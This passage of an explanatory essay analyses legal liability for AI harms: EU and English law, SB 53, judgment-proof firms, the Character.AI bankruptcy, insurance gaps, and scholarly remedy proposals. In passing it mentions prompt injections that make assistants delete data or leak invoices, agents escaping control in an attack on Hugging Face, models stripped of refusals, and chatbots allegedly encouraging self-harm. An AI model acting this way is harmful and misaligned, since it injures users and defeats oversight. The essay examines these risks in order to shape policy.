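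English law can also make a deployer pay when it isn't at fault. A hospital owes its patients a duty that it can't pass to anyone else, so an NHS trust could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it had taken every reasonable step. It would then have to recover the money from the tool's developer. This spares patients from working out which company made the mistake, but the trust is rarely the party that can prevent a flaw inside the tool most cheaply. If the trust's contract with the developer caps what it can recover, the developer will have too little reason to fix the flaw.

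Professionals can also be negligent for not using AI. Suppose a tool costs $2 a scan and catches a cancer that the radiologist would have missed in one scan out of 1,000, and each missed cancer does $500,000 of harm. The tool prevents an expected $500 of harm per scan, so a radiologist who had access to it and refused to use it would be negligent under Hand's formula.

More worryingly, the taskforce suggests that an application developer may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has already issued updates to fix risks. This seems to penalize careful firms, although A&O Shearman expects the danger of leaving a known fault unrepaired to outweigh this effect.

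When several careless parties contribute to one harm, English courts sometimes ask only whether each made a "material contribution", even if no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why this test could not apply to AI. The test would not quite resolve the earlier drug-warning example, because each skipped step was enough on its own to make the warning fail.

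In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it generally covers AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. It would cover a robot that dispensed the wrong tablets but probably not a chatbot that recommended them. This distinction is unrelated to the cost of preventing the mistake. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the Act's treatment of software.

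### Europe makes software a product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces a 1985 law for products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it online, and makes the manufacturer strictly liable if a defect causes harm. Free, open-source software is exempt if its supplier provides it outside a commercial activity.

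"Manufacturer" includes whoever develops the product, whoever sells it under their own name, and any firm that substantially modifies it outside the original manufacturer's control, which could include some fine-tuners. The maker of a defective component is also liable. If the pharmacy chain offered an assistant under its own brand, an injured patient might be able to claim from both the chain and the developer of the model. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative in Europe.

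Liability is joint and several, so the patient could recover the whole loss from either company, and the company that pays can seek a contribution from the other. The directive forbids contracts that exclude or limit a victim's rights, so a $100 cap in a consumer's terms would have no effect on these claims. But it mostly leaves companies free to divide the loss among themselves, so the pharmacy chain might have to pay a patient in full and recover only a year's fees from the developer. A manufacturer may agree in advance not to recover anything from a small software supplier, which helps start-ups survive but gives them less reason to find their own defects.

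The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume one if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or caused the damage through an obvious malfunction in normal use. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a victim who shows that a defect is likely can also benefit from a presumption. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The one for obvious malfunctions closely resembles what Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law, though his would apply to agents that nobody had sold.

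An attacker's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a defective assistant let a prompt injection destroy a family's photographs, the family could claim the full loss from the manufacturer. They would have to prove that the assistant was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Since nobody can build a model that resists every hidden instruction, a court would probably have to consider whether the manufacturer had limited the damage an attack could do.

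The directive's biggest limit is the kind of loss it covers. The table compares how the directive and American negligence law treat losses like those in the earlier examples.

| Loss | American negligence | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A user's death or physical injury | Covered | Covered |
| A psychiatric illness without physical injury | Covered only in limited circumstances | Covered if medically recognised |
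| A family's deleted photographs | Uncertain, as courts may not treat data as property | Covered |
| A company's deleted customer records | Uncertain, for the same reason | Not covered |
| An unwanted $4,000 commitment made by an agent | Usually not covered | Not covered |
| A retailer's $2 million loss from wrong prices | Usually a matter for the contract | Not covered |

The directive helps people harmed by flattery or bad medical advice the most, and does very little about the financial damage that agents are likely to cause. Even its coverage of bad advice may be disputed, because its preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product. That exclusion could lead to the same arguments over design and expression as in *Garcia*.

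Manufacturers can usually prevent defects in the model most cheaply. But a business that only uses someone else's agent and gives it access to too many accounts is not a manufacturer, so its victims have to rely on the negligence law of individual EU countries. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove, but later dropped it. Deployers in Europe may therefore have too little reason to limit what their agents can access.

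### Ordering precautions in advance

A legislature might not want to rely on damages, because victims who never learn which system harmed them won't sue, and some companies could not pay for the worst harms. A state can sue on the public's behalf, as California and Florida have done against OpenAI, but usually only after something has gone wrong. A legislature can instead pass a rule that requires a precaution whether or not anyone gets hurt.

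The disadvantage is that the legislature has to know which precautions are worth their cost. The EU's AI Act deals with this partly by giving different duties to different parties, including the "deployer", its term for the organisation that uses a system.

| Party | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform firms that build on it. For the most capable models, also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents | Since August 2025 |
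| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check the data, build in logging and human oversight, and verify compliance before sale | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

This mostly gives each precaution to the party that knows enough to take it. The model's provider can test the model once for everybody, the system's provider knows the intended use, and the deployer sees what happens each day. Human oversight is the weakest part, for the reasons Kretschmer and colleagues gave. The duties for high-risk systems also cover only certain uses, such as hiring, credit and medical devices. An assistant that reads a bookkeeper's email would probably fall outside them, although a prompt injection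 could do the bookkeeper serious financial harm.

A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it may also weaken the new Product Liability Directive. The directive presumes that a product is defective if the victim shows it broke mandatory safety rules, and victims can't use that presumption for breaches of the postponed duties until those duties apply.

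California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies only to developers of the most powerful models, and its main duties apply only to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The risks include a model acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

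SB 53 lets the developer choose its precautions, as Calabresi and Hirschoff would have recommended for a party that knows more than the court. It targets the right party when the danger is a nerve agent or an AI system that escapes control, but it does little about flattery, early refills or stolen invoices. The penalties are also small, at up to $1 million per violation. A developer that cared only about the penalty would skip a promised $20 million precaution unless it expected to be fined for more than 20 violations.

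The reporting duty may be more valuable than the penalties, because liability can discourage companies from looking for problems. Suppose a flaw will do $10 million of harm, but the developer expects to pay only $1 million because victims can't prove much without its help. Investigating would cost $100,000 and produce documents that victims could use, raising the expected damages to $4 million unless the developer fixed the flaw for $3 million. Investigating and fixing the flaw would therefore cost the developer $3.1 million, compared with $1 million for not looking. The developer saves money by not looking, even though spending the $3.1 million would prevent $10 million of harm.

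Ramakrishnan considers this a serious weakness of liability for AI, since the public depends on developers to discover the risks. In *Garcia*, for example, Conway allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies, partly because Google's own employees had studied the dangers of its chatbots. A company's lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to do such research.

Sharkey expects the opposite effect. She argues that product liability forces disclosure, as it has with medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration has limited resources to monitor the 11,000 drugs on the market, and lawsuits have uncovered dangers that it missed. She sees liability as a way to learn about AI's risks while regulators work out which rules to write, and she eventually wants both liability and regulation.

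The drug example supports having both regulation and liability more than it supports starting with liability. Drug companies must run trials before they can sell anything, so they can't avoid learning about a danger by choosing not to look. AI developers in the United States have no general duty like this. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that harm someone after failing to investigate the risk or to hire independent evaluators. In the $10 million example, an expected penalty of more than $2.1 million for not looking would make investigating worthwhile. He doubts that such penalties would be enough for frontier AI, and would also require developers to investigate and have independent experts or officials check their work before anyone is harmed.

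## When the responsible party cannot pay

Damages and indemnities give a party a reason to be careful only if it has money to lose. A party with too few assets to pay the damages it may owe is "judgment-proof", and it may skip a cheap precaution even when it would certainly be held liable.

### A $1 billion risk in a $10 million firm

Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so the firm should take a precaution costing $1 million a year that would remove the risk. But the firm can lose only its $10 million, which makes its expected liability $100,000 a year. Skipping the precaution therefore saves it $900,000 a year on average.

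Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021), which applies the idea to AI, gives a later version of Shavell's formula for strict liability. A firm that spends x on care, has a chance p(x) of an accident and owns assets y will minimise

x + p(x)y.

If the harm is h, the socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. When y is smaller than h, the firm spends too little on care. In the example, h is 100 times y, so the firm stops spending when one more dollar of care would still prevent $100 of expected harm.

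A firm can have enough reason to take precautions even if it couldn't pay for the whole loss. The firm in this example would buy the $1 million precaution if it had a little over $100 million in assets, although it could pay only about a tenth of the damages. Very cheap precautions, such as the $26 safety test for a fine-tuned model, are worth buying even for a firm with very few assets.

Negligence can also work better than strict liability here. Suppose the only precaution available costs $80,000 and halves the risk. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the $10 million firm's expected liability by $50,000, so the firm skips it. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, so the firm takes it to avoid the full $100,000 in expected liability.

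### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, about nine months after agreeing to settle Megan Garcia's lawsuit and four others. Other families had alleged that the app encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence, or showed their children sexual content, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story reprinted by Egypt Independent.

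The lawsuits alone probably did not cause the bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the news site 404 Media's figures from the chief executive's court declaration. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company partly blamed legal costs but described a business that was unsustainable even without them.

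The lawsuits made Character.ai harder to rescue. An investment bank approached about 28 possible buyers or partners and got one proposal, which did not lead to a deal. The feedback was that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great", according to the court declaration quoted in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026).

Claimants may still recover something. Character.ai had about $59.4 million in the bank (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). In December, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), of which $24.7 million was cash (The News International). Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, and paid $7.5 million of that before the bankruptcy. If the court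 approves both deals, the bank balance, the cash from the auction and Disney's remaining $12.5 million come to about $97 million, minus the cost of the bankruptcy and whatever the company loses before the deals close.

Against that, Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. The unsettled lawsuits could add a lot to those debts, since ten deaths valued at $10 million each would use up all $97 million. Pennsylvania and Kentucky, which are also in litigation with the company, are among its largest unsecured creditors. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not explain how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits. The company called the sale process "a successful outcome for all of our stakeholders", but it is too early to tell whether that is true for the families.

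Insurers have reimbursed Character.AI for certain settlements, so the company did not bear the full cost of those settlements.

The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) describes such sales as one of the most common tools in American bankruptcy. Selling this way should raise the price, because the buyer doesn't expect to inherit old lawsuits, and a higher price leaves more for claimants. But it is worse for a victim who discovers the harm later, when the old company may have closed and the new owner may not be liable for what happened before the sale.

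The new owner, Smirks and Pangs, might also be unable to pay a court judgment. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company was formed in November 2026 and is owned by a venture fund. Someone harmed by the app next year could normally claim only against Smirks and Pangs and its insurance, not against the fund's other investments.

Much of Character.AI's value had already left with its staff. Disney hired most of them and expects to spend about $180 million on them over three years, nine times what it is paying the company. Rijo (2026), in *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company*, quotes a term sheet under which this money goes directly to the employees. Creditors have no claim on it. That is reasonable, because Disney is mostly paying for future work. But an AI company is a worse source of compensation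 than a factory owner, because much of its value can leave with its staff.

A company that cannot pay damages may still be able to afford precautions. At the $2 per account assumed earlier, checking the age of all 21 million accounts included in the sale would have cost $42 million, which Character.AI could hardly have afforded. Checking only the 5% most likely to belong to children would have cost $2.1 million, about what the company lost in a week.

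### Small deployers, users and open-weight models

Most deployers are much smaller than Character.AI. Suppose two people run a company that sells a bookkeeping assistant. The company has $50,000 in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a prompt injection that costs its customers $2 million. A $500 review of the assistant's permissions would prevent most of the $2,000 in expected harm, but the company's expected liability is only $50 because it can pay no more than its assets. Even if bankruptcy also cost the owners a business worth $300,000 to them, their expected loss would be only $350, so they would still skip the review.

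Individual users often have even less. An unlimited indemnity in consumer terms is therefore worth no more than what the user owns, so a developer can't rely on it for protection from misuse.

Compensation is even harder to get when the model is open-weight. A large company such as Meta can pay substantial damages, but a hobbyist who posts a model modified to remove its refusals may be anonymous and have no money. The hobbyist also can't cover the risk by charging more, because the model is free. An injured person could sue the original developer, which has money, but the developer lost control of the weights when it published them. Character.AI had begun to train open-weight models further to save money, so in future cases of this kind, the developer able to pay may never have dealt with the app's operator.

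Even the largest developers could not pay for all the harm from a big enough disaster. If a company worth $500 billion helped to cause a pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 5% of the harm.

### What insurers exclude

Insurance could cover what the responsible party cannot pay, but some insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risks. ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions in 2025 for use in general liability policies from 2026. According to the law firm Honigman, the exclusions remove cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other injuries "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". Several major insurers have adopted these exclusions or similar ones. The wording is broad enough to exclude claims over a death that followed conversations with a chatbot.

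Other policies leave gaps too.

| Type of policy | Gap for AI failures, according to Honigman |
|---|---|
| Technology errors and omissions, for suppliers | Often excludes losses from hallucinations, copyright infringement and data revealed in outputs |
| Professional liability, for doctors or lawyers, for example | May exclude mistakes made by relying on another company's AI |
| Cyber | Concentrates on data breaches and network security, not on bad answers |
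| Directors' and officers' | Some forms exclude any claim arising from the use or development of AI |

A cyber policy might therefore pay when a prompt injection leaks a firm's invoices but not when an assistant misstates a dose. Honigman reports that one in five commercial insurers had an AI-related loss in 2025 and that policies fully covered only about half of those losses. Some insurers now sell separate AI policies, but few businesses have bought them. The ISO exclusions are optional, so a business has to read its own policy to know whether it is covered.

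Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because a flaw in one popular model can cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day, which house fires rarely do.

The same problem weakens indemnities. Suppose a supplier with $3 million in assets promises to cover its customers' losses, and one flaw costs ten customers $2 million each. The supplier owes $20 million and can pay 15 cents on the dollar, so each customer gets $300,000 instead of $2 million. A $10 million insurance policy that covered the loss would raise that to $1.3 million. A policy that excluded AI would add nothing, even if the supplier had shown its customers an insurance certificate.

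### Logue and Geistfeld on who should insure

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) argues that manufacturers and deployers should pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of their AI systems, even if no one was careless. His argument depends on three conditions.

The company must be the "cheapest deterrable cost avoider", as the developer was for nerve-agent instructions. Consumers must be hard to deter. Logue thinks they are, partly because of cognitive biases and partly because health and disability insurers don't charge more to people who use risky AI products, so a customer who switches to a safer product saves nothing on premiums. The remaining accidents must also be largely independent, so that an insurer can spread the cost.

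Logue proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. Officials would decide claims and pay fixed benefits, and victims would lose the right to sue under state law for covered injuries. He would not extend the scheme to AI that gives financial or legal advice. A market crash hurts every investor at once, and an adviser who had to insure against one would be paying for losses it can't control. Developers and advisers would still be liable for negligent advice, and strictly liable for failing to carry out instructions properly.

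The third condition is doubtful for some physical harms as well. One faulty update could cause crashes across a million cars, whereas crashes by human drivers usually have separate causes. No-fault liability also doesn't help a victim if the company is bankrupt. Workers' compensation avoids this problem because American states generally require employers to carry insurance or prove that they can pay. An AI scheme would need a similar rule.

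Geistfeld (2026) opposes strict liability of this general kind in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, a paper dated a month before Logue's. Many victims already have health insurance. If companies must also insure against the same injuries, customers pay for both policies, one through premiums and the other through higher prices. Strict liability could then leave customers worse off even if it made products safer.

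Suppose an AI product causes $10 million a year in medical bills, all covered by its users' health insurance. Under strict liability, the company's insurer pays those bills instead and spends another $5 million on lawyers and administration. Even if health insurers cut their premiums by the full $10 million, users pay $5 million more in total. Strict liability is worth having only if it prevents at least $5 million more harm than a negligence rule would. If health premiums don't fall, it has to prevent even more.

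Both scholars start from the fact that health insurers already pay for many injuries. Logue argues that this gives users too little reason to avoid risky products, while Geistfeld concludes that a second layer of insurance is wasteful. Who is right depends on how much safer strict liability makes products and how much each claim costs to handle. Logue's fixed benefits and administrative decisions might keep handling costs down. Geistfeld's objection is strongest for injuries that mostly produce medical bills and much weaker for a child's death, because health insurance pays nothing for the parents' loss.

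### What would make the $10 million firm act?

For the earlier example of a firm with a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, the table shows how much the $1 million precaution would save the firm under different remedies, assuming that victims can always prove their case.

| Remedy | Saving to the firm | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $100,000 | No |
| Compulsory insurance of $200 million, priced according to precautions | $2.1 million | Yes |
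| The same insurance at a flat price | $100,000 | No |
| A solvent developer pays what the firm can't | $100,000 | Only if the developer insists |
| A $5 million award after each near miss | $1.1 million | Yes |
| A fund paid for equally by 100 firms | About $200,000 | No |
| A $3 million fine, with half of violations caught | $1.6 million | Yes |

**Compulsory insurance** works in this example, although it covers only a fifth of the loss, because the insurer drops a $2 million premium if the firm takes the precaution. The firm would never buy this policy voluntarily, since the $2 million would mainly protect other people. Insurers would also press deployers to choose safer models, and deployers would ask developers for test results. But if insurers can't observe precautions, insurance can make matters worse, because a rich company that used to take care for fear of a lawsuit may stop once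 the insurer is paying. A flat premium would still discourage some risky products by raising their cost.

**Making a solvent developer liable** gives the developer an incentive to prevent failures. It would expect to pay $9.9 million a year for this customer's failures, so it would require the precaution as a condition of access. It can do that through a hosted service but not with downloaded weights. It might also refuse small customers, because it would lose money by spending $2,000 to vet a deployer that brings in $500. Deployers that can pay damages could become less careful if victims always sued the developer, so the developer should be able to recover those deployers' share of the damages. Holding every supplier liable would discourage firms from selling harmless components. Limiting liability to firms that could have required the precaution would reduce that problem.

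The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes **punitive damages for near misses** in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A company can't pay for a catastrophe after it happens, so Weil would have courts charge it for the risk of one when a smaller accident reveals that risk. He would allow this even without malice or recklessness, which American courts usually require for punitive damages.

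The table assumes that near misses are 20 times as common as the disaster and that the precaution prevents both. Charging the firm for all the harm it could not pay for would require damages of $49.5 million per near miss, which would bankrupt it, but $5 million is enough to change its decision. The attack on Hugging Face might be a candidate for such an award if a court found that the escaped agents could easily have done far more damage. These awards would bring more near misses to light by giving victims of small accidents a stronger reason to sue, but developers would also have more reason to hide them, so Weil's proposal needs a reporting duty. The proposal would also misdirect effort if the small accidents had little in common with the catastrophe.

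**A compensation fund** is the best of these remedies for someone harmed by an anonymous fine-tuner or a company that no longer exists. In Britain, motor insurers pay for a similar arrangement for people hit by uninsured drivers. But if 100 firms pay an equal levy, a careless firm bears only 1% of what it costs the fund, and careful firms pay most of the rest. Basing the levy on measured failure rates would help, but the measurements would have to be hard to game, and small deployers would need a simple version, perhaps a surcharge on each model they use.

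**Rules imposed before any harm** avoid the problem most directly, because a firm that can't afford $1 billion in damages may still be able to afford a $3 million fine. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* also favours safety regulation set in advance. However, a deployer may stop looking for other risks once it complies. For open-weight models, the rules have to apply to the original developer before release.
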